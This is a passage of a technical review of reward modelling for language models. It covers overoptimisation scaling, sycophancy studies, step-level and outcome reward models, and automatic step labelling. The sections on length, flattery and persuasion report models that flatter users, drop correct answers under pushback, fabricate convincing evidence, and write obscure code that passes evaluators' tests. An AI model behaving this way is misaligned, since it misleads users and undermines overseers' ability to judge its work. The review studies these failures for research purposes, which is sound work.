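Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

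√(min(log M, K))

If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of m random answers beats the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations, so each further gain requires multiplying the number of candidates. The KL budget, K, limits how selective the policy can be, and the comparisons limit the number of answers, M, that can be ranked. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has no reliable basis for choosing between answers.

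The team tested the part of the rule that covers data, using a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted well, although a plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Returns diminish steeply under either formula. Taken literally, the rule means that 500 times as many comparisons, the full range of the experiment, raise the gain by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. They didn't train a policy or use human preferences.

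### Length, flattery and persuasion

Experiments that use a gold reward model in place of human raters cannot measure what happens when the raters themselves are wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, and most of the evidence from actual use concerns such rater errors.

Length is the plainest case. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from preference training in its tests. In the 2024 experiments with DPO-style methods, correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

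Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

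The team then looked for the cause in the preference data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers using 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, and fitted a model that predicted people's choices from these features. Agreeing with the user was consistently among the best predictors. But each feature's effect was modest, at most about six percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

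The reward model behind Claude 2 showed the same mixture. On a set of common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was harsh because the researchers had picked each agreeable answer as the best of 4,096.

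Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling reduced two forms of it, reinforcement learning increased two, and some was present before reinforcement learning began. So Sharma and colleagues have good evidence that preference rewards allow sycophancy to persist, and weaker evidence that they cause it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. Post-training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference training, so this finding alone does not show that preference rewards cause the behaviour.

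The best-known failure in a product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but it did well on the standard evaluations, users in a trial liked it, and no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the ratings' contribution is the company's own estimate.

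In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether careful, paid judges are harder to fool than users giving a quick thumbs-up. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for being right.

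Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The more worrying result concerns wrong outputs:

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
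| Programs, two simple unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote hard-to-read programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Its reward was a short program that imitated how people check code, so it was not strictly a learned reward. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and evaluators were misled far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, not the algorithm. The models had about 7 billion weights and the evaluators had little time, so the exact rates will not carry over to other settings.

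### Accurate but too flat to teach

All these failures come from a reward that is wrong somewhere, but a reward model can also train a policy badly when it ranks every answer correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to low reward variance, meaning that the scores differ little across the answers the policy tends to write.

The update depends on each answer's advantage, calculated here as its score minus the average score of the group. Suppose one reward model scores three answers, from worst to best, at 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. It ranks them correctly, but the advantages are only −0.01, 0 and +0.01. A second reward model scores the same answers at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. It puts the top two in the wrong order, but it gives the worst answer an advantage of −0.5, which pushes the policy away from that answer 50 times as hard.

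Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to 1 / (reward variance)^(1/3). Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, so they also ran experiments. A strong reward model played the part of the true reward, and a language model with 2.8 billion weights learned from various substitutes, all put on a common scale:

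| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but compressed their scores into a narrow range improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one imperfect reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

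Accuracy still matters. Among publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise with it. Variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

None of this applies to best-of-N, which uses only the reward model's ranking of the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Accuracy benchmarks are therefore more useful for choosing a reward model to pick among finished answers than for choosing one to use in training.

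### What the remedies achieved

One remedy is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and distrust answers on which they disagree, for example by using the lowest score. Coste and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a version of Gao and colleagues' set-up. The ensembles practically eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-N and, with a small KL penalty, prevented it in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also found that ensembles beat single reward models, but the policy could still exploit errors that all the members shared. For example, if every labeler prefers long answers, all the reward models will learn to score long answers highly.

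Fresh preference data addresses the shift more directly, because people judge the answers that the policy writes now. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that if training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain is β × d × log k higher than in a single round. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, one round of distance 4 gains 2.6, while four rounds of distance 1 gain 4.0. These predictions assume that α and β stay the same in every round. Razin and colleagues' results support the general idea. Reward models trained on the policy's own answers ranked those answers better and separated them more widely, while those trained mostly on other models' answers tended to cause reward hacking. But fresh comparisons cannot correct a bias in the people who make them.

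Generative reward models write a critique of an answer and then derive a score from it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that in some reasoning tasks these models typically beat ordinary reward models built on the same language model. The advantage is clearest when they choose among finished answers or guide a search, so their value as a training reward is less certain. They tend to improve as the underlying language model gets better at reasoning. However, writing a critique for every rollout is slow and adds to the cost of training.

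Written rubrics break the judgement of an answer into smaller questions. For a medical query, these might include whether the answer recommends emergency care and whether it mentions a dangerous drug interaction. A language model checks each item, and a weighted total becomes the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) found that this improved results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, by more than a quarter at best, compared with a judge that gave one overall rating. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so it favours a policy trained that way.

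*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) compared several forms of feedback on a broader set of tests. Of these, only checklists drawn from each instruction improved a 7-billion-weight model on all five benchmarks. A rubric makes it easier to see what the policy is rewarded for, and a developer can add an item when the policy finds a new way to exploit the reward. But a rubric still gives one score for the whole answer, and a policy can learn to satisfy the listed items while neglecting whatever the list leaves out.

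## Human grading of reasoning steps, 2021–2023

In mathematics, a program can compare a model's final answer with the correct one. This seems to avoid the trouble with learned rewards, but a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model trained on answer checks. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model calculated six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12. An answer check gives this solution the same reward as a sound one.

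A reward model can be trained on feedback about the final result, called outcome supervision, or on feedback about each step, called process supervision. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines both types of model. An outcome reward model (ORM) takes a problem and a complete solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) takes the problem, the steps so far and the newest step, and estimates the probability that the newest step is correct.

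A developer can use these scores to choose among finished solutions, to guide a search for the next step, or to train the policy. The best-known result of this period concerns only the first use.

### A solution with a wrong third step

Here is an invented problem. A school buys 6 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 2 pencils to each of 30 pupils, and splits the rest equally between 2 teachers. How many does each teacher get? The correct answer is 6, but a model writes this:

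| Step | Working | Outcome label | Step label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 12 = 72 pencils in total | wrong | correct |
| 2 | 30 × 2 = 60 go to the pupils | wrong | correct |
| 3 | 72 − 60 = 14 are left | wrong | incorrect |
| 4 | 14 / 2 = 7 for each teacher | wrong | none |

The answer check produces one label, which ORM training typically applies to every part of the solution. Training on this solution therefore lowers the ORM's estimate for the two correct steps as well as for the incorrect subtraction in step 3. The ORM can learn that step 3 was at fault only by comparison with other solutions, such as ones that begin with the same two steps and end correctly. The step labels show directly where the mistake is.

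Step 4 has no label because it divides correctly but starts from a wrong number. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain that steps after a mistake inherit it, so their correctness is not well defined.

Suppose the model makes a second slip and writes 14 / 2 = 6. The final answer is now right, so all four lines get the outcome label "right", including the two bad ones. The step labels still mark the third line as incorrect. If every step is correct, the two kinds of label carry the same information.

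### Verifiers trained on final answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The OpenAI team trained an outcome reward model, called a verifier. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and the verifier learned to predict the marks. For each test problem, the verifier scored 100 new solutions and picked the one with the highest score.

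With a verifier, a model with 6 billion weights slightly outperformed a model with 175 billion weights that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues compare the gain to making the model 30 times larger. But writing 100 solutions with the small model takes roughly three times as much computation as writing one with the large model.

The verifier already scored each solution after every token, although nobody had graded the steps. It eventually did better than a version that scored only finished solutions. But accuracy fell when it chose among more than about 400 solutions, probably because of overoptimisation. Cobbe and colleagues also acknowledged that their marking counted flawed solutions as correct whenever the final answer was right.

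### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome and process supervision on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter language model. They measured the share of test problems with a wrong final answer. They also measured reasoning error, the share of solutions with correct final answers in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

Some models started from a prompt with five worked examples. Others first learned to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision because those solutions demonstrate every step. Some of the models then went through a form of reinforcement learning called expert iteration, in which the model writes many attempts, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model learns to imitate them. The team tried three filters:

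- The answer check kept solutions with the right final answer.
- The ORM kept the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions.
- The PRM kept the highest-scoring of 96 candidates for the next step, and the model continued from there.

To train the PRM, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. At test time, every model generated 96 solutions per problem. The team chose among them by majority vote, which takes the most common answer, or by a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

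| Starting point | Reinforcement learning | Choice among 96 | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | none | majority vote | 41.5% | not measured |
| Five examples | answer check | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | none | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | answer check | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Five examples | none | ORM | 27.8% | not measured |
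| Five examples | answer check | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | none | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | none | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions | answer check | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Five examples | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on answer checks had nearly as low a final-answer error rate as imitating human solutions, at 23.5% against 22.3% with majority voting and 16.6% against 14.8% with an outcome reward model (ORM). It needed only one to four tokens of supervision per problem, compared with hundreds for a written solution. But it led to far more reasoning errors, 19.8% against 11.4% with majority voting and 12.4% against 4.4% with an ORM.

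Most of that difference comes from the human-written solutions, not from step labels. When the same imitation-trained model chose its answers with the PRM instead of the ORM, reasoning errors fell only from 4.4% to 3.5%. Raters often disagreed about these solutions, so this change is too small to mean much. If a mistake counts only when both raters marked it, the rates are 0.6% with the ORM and 0.5% with the PRM.

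The ORM did so well partly because it had learned to recognise bad steps. Its predictions matched 85% of the human step labels, but only 77% of the final-answer labels it had been trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a faulty step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

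This study also used step scores in training. The effect on the policy is clearest when each model writes a single solution, with no reward model choosing among several. Under this test, the imitation-trained model got 41.1% of problems wrong. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 35.0% with answer checks, 34.4% with the PRM and 31.2% with the ORM. The two kinds of feedback were not compared on equal terms, because the ORM had learned from 96 solutions per training problem, while the PRM was a copy of an ORM adjusted on a small set of human labels. Still, the results give no sign that step scores trained the policy more efficiently.

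In early experiments, the team also used the scores to choose the best candidate at each step instead of the best finished solution. This raised final-answer error by about one percentage point with the PRM and three with the ORM. Often all 96 candidates for a step contained the same mistake, so there was no good one to choose.

### PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human grading. The problems came from MATH, a set of 12,500 at high-school competition level. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line.

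Labelers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. For most of the project, they stopped at the first negative step.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. It includes 4,500 problems from MATH's original test set, so the team tested its models on the remaining 500.

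The team scored a whole solution by multiplying the PRM's probabilities for its steps, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. If the PRM gives the four pencil steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.40, the solution scores 0.04. A correct solution with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96 scores 0.87. Multiplication slightly penalises long solutions, because even a good step has a probability below 1. Using the lowest step probability avoids this, but it gave almost the same accuracy, 77.6% compared with 78.2% for the product.

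The 78.2% is the share of test problems solved when the PRM chose among 1,860 solutions to each. The figures for the two alternatives on MATH come from Lightman (2023), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the study. The team also tested the methods on 234 questions from science exams and mathematics contests released after GPT-4's training data was compiled:

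| Method of choosing | MATH | Recent exams, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The process reward model's lead over the outcome reward model on MATH grew as the number of solutions to choose from increased. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse with more solutions, a mild case of overoptimisation, while the process reward model's performance stayed about the same.

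These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a controlled comparison with much smaller models. They used the large PRM in place of human labelers to give three kinds of feedback on the same solutions: step labels, a single label saying whether the large PRM found any faulty step, and a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best for every amount of data. The single label from the large PRM also beat the answer check, which suggests that part of the PRM's advantage comes from not rewarding bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute the rest to easier credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so marking another one wrong adds little information, but showing where the mistake occurs is still useful.

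That comparison gave each method the same number of solutions, but an ORM can be trained on many more solutions for the same money because checking answers in mathematics costs almost nothing. Lightman said in his talk that a lot more data might close the remaining gap. The large-scale results give reason to doubt this, since the ORM there was trained on about ten times as many solutions as the PRM and still did worse.

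The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Uesato and colleagues had few step grades and many answer checks, and the scaling curves of Lightman and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of feedback give roughly equal results under those conditions.

### Choosing which solutions to grade

Active learning means choosing the examples likely to teach a model most. Lightman and colleagues mainly showed labelers solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly with the current process reward model (PRM). The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these solutions, so grading them corrected a known error, while grading solutions with obvious mistakes would have taught it less.

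To measure the benefit, the team trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. They then selected solutions for labelling: 80% were the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. Random selection would need about 2.6 times as much labelled data to reach the same accuracy. This estimate comes from lines fitted to the small-scale results, in which the large PRM again supplied the labels instead of people.

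In the full project, the team also retrained the PRM between rounds of labelling. Retraining in the small-scale experiment was unstable and brought no benefit, and the team could not find out why. The method also relies on checking answers to identify wrong solutions, so it is harder to apply where answers are difficult to check.

### Why people cite the study for training efficiency

Lightman and colleagues used a fixed generator (the model that writes the solutions) and applied the PRM only to choose among its finished solutions. The study therefore shows that step labels can train a better reward model, but not that a policy learns faster from step rewards. The 2.6-fold gain is in the labels needed to train the reward model, not the rollouts needed to train a policy.

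*Let's Verify Step by Step* is clear that "supervision" refers to the training of the reward model, and it calls reinforcement learning of the generator, the model that writes the solutions, a natural next step. This was easy to miss because two descriptions of the study sound like reinforcement learning of the generator. The paper's abstract describes process supervision as better "for training models to solve problems", and OpenAI's 2023 announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, opens by saying that the company had trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning".

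If the location of a mistake helps a reward model learn, the same credit assignment argument plausibly applies to a policy. *VeriGate* (2026) cites the study among works that it credits with showing improved "credit assignment and learning efficiency". However, as with preference rewards, a model that picks well among finished answers can still be a poor training reward, and *VeriGate* warns that policies can exploit a PRM's mistakes. Lightman described the use of these labels to train models that write better solutions as an open question.

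### Expert labels and the boundaries of a step

Grading mathematical reasoning requires people who can follow it. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates and accepted 21, then discarded the work of four who disagreed too often with the others. For MATH, OpenAI recruited mathematics and physics PhD students, and Lightman said that harder problems would need people with even more expertise. At 20 seconds each, 800,000 labels would take about 4,400 hours. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes human step labels as reliable but expensive and hard to scale. The cost of human labels led other researchers to estimate step labels by sampling many continuations from each step.

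The first stage of OpenAI's project was especially slow. Labelers graded several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were bad. Many solutions became long series of reasonable remarks that made little progress. The team then switched to grading complete solutions up to the first mistake. The first stage supplied only about 5% of the labels.

Human labels are also least consistent for solutions with the right answer, where checking the answer can't reveal faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues' raters agreed 92% of the time on the first mistake in the training solutions, after the team had removed unreliable raters. For solutions with the right answer, raters agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was sound. Most of those solutions were sound, so much of that agreement would have happened by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their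 agreement was only 0.34.

It is also unclear what counts as a step. Both studies split solutions at line breaks, and OpenAI first trained its generator to put each step on its own line. But a line can contain three calculations or none. One rater in Uesato and colleagues' study marked a solution wrong because of a blank line before the final answer. Even when the boundaries are clear, people can disagree about what makes a step bad. Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if it was false or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the answer. OpenAI's neutral label covered steps that were true but made no progress.

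Outside mathematics, steps may be easier to separate but harder to grade. When a language model uses software to complete a task, each command is a natural step. But *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate this from the task's outcome.

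## Step scores without human labels, 2023–2025

From 2023, researchers replaced human step labels with easy checks of the final answer. They cut a solution off after a step, had a language model finish it many times, and used the share of completions that reached the correct answer as the value of the partial solution. This average over random samples is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value function.

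### Eight completions per step

Suppose a researcher samples eight completions after each of the first three steps of a solution:

| Solution cut off after | Correct completions | Estimated value | Credit for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4 of 8 | 0.500 | |
| Step 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.750 | +0.250 |
| Step 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.625 |

The credit for a step is its advantage, the change in value. Crediting step 1 would take eight more attempts from the bare problem.

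Eight samples give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is p, the standard error from n completions is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.18 when p is one half and n is 8. The credit for step 2 is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.23, nearly as large as the credit. A useless step that left the chance of success at one half would appear to raise it by 0.25 or more about 23% of the time. The credit for step 3 is much clearer because it is more than three times its standard error.

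Halving the error takes four times as many completions. To bring the error on step 2's credit down to 0.05, the researcher would need about 175 completions at each point. Even eight completions after each of the first nine steps of a ten-step solution add up to 72. These are half a solution long on average, so generating them takes about as much compute as writing 36 more solutions.

### Math-Shepherd

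*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a process reward model (PRM) on estimates like these. Two language models generated about 440,000 solutions to the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. Another model, the "completer", then finished each partial solution eight times.

The team considered soft labels, which are the share of correct completions, and hard labels, which are 1 if at least one completion is correct and 0 otherwise. In the example above, the soft labels are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.125, but all three hard labels are 1, which hides the drop at step 3. The team used hard labels because they were easier to train on, and found no substantial difference in how well PRMs trained on the two kinds of label chose answers.

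When the team graded 160 steps by hand, hard labels from four completions were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell with more completions, because each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer after a bad step. A completer that recovers from a mistake 5% of the time would label it good 19% of the time with four completions and 34% with eight. The 86% figure came from a completer with 70 billion weights, but a 7-billion-weight completer labelled the actual dataset.

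Wang and colleagues tested the PRM in two uses. It chose among 256 finished solutions by a 70-billion-weight model, and it trained a 7-billion-weight model with PPO, which gave a reward at the end of every step. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Use and test set | No reward model | Outcome reward model | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 256, GSM8K | 88.0 (majority vote) | 91.8 | 93.2 |
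| Choosing among 256, MATH | 39.4 (majority vote) | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| Training, then one answer, GSM8K | 77.9 (before PPO) | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Training, then one answer, MATH | 28.6 (before PPO) | 31.3 | 33.0 |

The training results are early evidence that step rewards can beat an outcome reward model in reinforcement learning. On a second model, step rewards led by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH. But the team did not run PPO with the answer check as the reward, which would have needed no reward model.

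The comparison also doesn't account for the computation needed to generate the completions. Both reward models learned from the same solutions, but the outcome labels needed no extra sampling. If a solution has five steps on average, the step labels took around 14 million completions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation but say it still costs far less than human labels. They do not test how well an outcome reward model would perform if the same computation were spent on more solutions.

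The PRM also became less useful as the policy improved. When it selected among the trained policy's solutions on MATH, accuracy was 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for a majority vote. Wang and colleagues think the reward model, built for the weaker policy, was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger one.

### Finding the first error with fewer completions

An automatic method can stop at the first mistake, as the human labelers of PRM800K mostly did. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* describes OmegaPRM, a Google DeepMind method that finds this mistake by binary search. For a wrong solution cut into 16 pieces, the program first samples eight completions after piece 8. If any of them is correct, it assumes that the first half is sound and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. Four rounds find the faulty piece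 with 32 completions, compared with 128 for testing every piece.

OmegaPRM also stores the completions in a tree so that later searches can start from them. The method favours completions that began from a promising point but ended in a wrong answer. This follows the PRM800K project, which showed labelers the most convincing wrong solutions.

With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and the step-by-step method produced 200,000, a 75-fold difference. This comparison counts the completions, but it does not measure how efficiently a policy learns from the labels.

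The paper's best-known result is a rise from 51% to 69.4% on the 500 MATH test problems for a version of Google's Gemini Pro. Most of the rise comes from voting. The 51% is for one answer per problem, while the 69.4% is for a vote among 64 answers weighted by PRM scores. A plain majority vote among 64 answers reached 67.2%, so the PRM added 2.2 points. Weighting the votes with PRMs trained on PRM800K and on the *Math-Shepherd* data gave 67.6% and 67.2%, respectively. For the open model Gemma 2 27B, majority voting raised the score from 42.3% to 54.7%, and weighting the votes by OmegaPRM scores raised it to 58.2%. None of these tests involved training a policy on the PRM scores.

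Soft labels mattered more here than in *Math-Shepherd*. A PRM trained on them classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) also uses soft labels, and explains that they make estimates near 0.5, which are the least certain, influence the PRM less.

Later work further reduced the computation needed to label steps. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) examined 22,000 wrong solutions and found that the position of the first error depends strongly on the problem's difficulty. Its search for the first error therefore starts where an error is likely instead of in the middle of the solution.

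All these searches assume that a model never recovers from an error and that it sometimes succeeds when it has made none. If a completer corrects an early mistake, the search continues in the wrong half of the solution. If the problem is so hard that eight completions fail after a correct beginning, the search wrongly locates an error there. OmegaPRM's developers left out the easiest and hardest problems to limit both kinds of noise.

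### Solutions from tree search as training data

In *Math-Shepherd* and OmegaPRM, the completions serve only to label steps. In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained the policy on the solutions their search found. At each point in the search tree, a small language model proposes several next steps, each written both in words and as Python code. The search discards steps whose code does not run. After many rollouts, each remaining step has an average value that reflects how often it led to a right answer.

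The policy then learns to imitate good solutions from the tree. A second model, called a process preference model, learns to judge steps without being trained on the raw values as exact scores. The two improved models run the next round of search, much as AlphaGo Zero's network and search improved each other. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, however, the policy imitates whole solutions instead of learning a distribution over moves from visit counts.

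Over four rounds, the team generated millions of solutions to 747,000 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, improved from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH. On AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, the system solved 8 of 15 problems on average.

These scores measure the policy combined with a test-time search guided by the preference model, so they do not isolate what the policy learned. They are also accuracies, which do not account for the compute used to run the search or generate the millions of solutions. The code check in *rStar-Math* removes some bad steps, but a program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing.

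### Measuring progress with another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reported in *Rewarding Progress* that PRMs with automatic labels had so far improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over outcome reward models. The team, mostly from Google, thought the PRMs' scores were measuring the wrong thing.

Setlur and colleagues objected to scoring a step by the value of the solution so far. Suppose a search is working on two partial solutions, with values of 0.60 and 0.30. A poor step lowers the first to 0.55, and a good one raises the second to 0.50. A search that can keep only one would keep the first, even though its latest step made it worse. The change in value, −0.05 for the first and +0.20 for the second, measures the step separately from the work before it. They therefore combined the value with the change in value, so that the search also explores less promising solutions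 that are improving.

The change also depends on which model finishes the solution. If the policy being trained finishes it, the change equals the step's advantage under that policy. Averaged over many rollouts, the policy gradient already weights each step by this advantage, so adding it as a bonus only makes the update larger. If a very strong model finishes the solution, it succeeds after good and bad steps alike, so the change is close to zero.

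Setlur and colleagues use a separate policy, the "prover", whose success depends heavily on the steps that the trained policy tends to write. One way to build a prover is to let the original policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Here is an example with two possible next steps:

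| Prover | Value after the worse step | Value after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In this example, the step scores differ most with four attempts, and best of 4 also worked best in the team's search experiments with a 2-billion-weight model. A policy learns little from scores that barely differ, as with Razin and colleagues' flat reward models. The prover must also broadly agree with the policy about which steps are better, or its scores will conflict with the outcome reward. The prover need not be the stronger model. When the team trained policies with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, the 2-billion-weight model was the better prover for both.

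In practice, a reward model called a process advantage verifier predicts the prover's values. The total reward for a step is

Q(s, a) + α × (change in the prover's chance of success)

where Q comes from the outcome reward and α sets the weight of the second part. A step that makes progress can therefore gain probability even in a rollout that ends with a wrong answer.

According to the abstract, search is over 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. The efficiency gain reported in the results section is up to 10 times for the two smaller models. These ratios count the extra candidate steps that the search samples while solving a test problem, but not the completions used to train the verifier.

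Search also needs an especially accurate verifier, because it repeatedly picks the highest score. If 16 next steps are equally good and each score has a random error of 0.1, the highest score is about 0.18 too high on average. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) finds that noisy PRM scores can make a search keep hopeless partial solutions and discard promising ones, more so as the reasoning gets longer. It proposes a selection rule that accounts for errors in the scores without retraining the PRM.

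Setlur and colleagues report that training with step rewards gave more than 7% higher accuracy than training with outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the iterations. The trained policies also solved some problems that the original policy had missed in 256 attempts. This is much stronger evidence for step rewards in training than the earlier gains of 1–2%.

The sixfold gain is evidence of sample efficiency, but it leaves out the completions used to train the verifier. The team collected over 300,000 partial solutions for each base policy and sampled 20 completions from each solution, or about 6 million per policy. The reinforcement learning run for the 2-billion-weight model had 10,000 updates with a batch size of 32, which is about 320,000 rollouts if each item in a batch is one rollout. A sixfold gain would save about 270,000 of those. The completions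 are shorter than full rollouts, but they still took far more compute than they saved in this one run. Step rewards could reduce total compute if a developer used the same verifier for many runs, or for much longer ones.

### Testing and replacing PPO's value network

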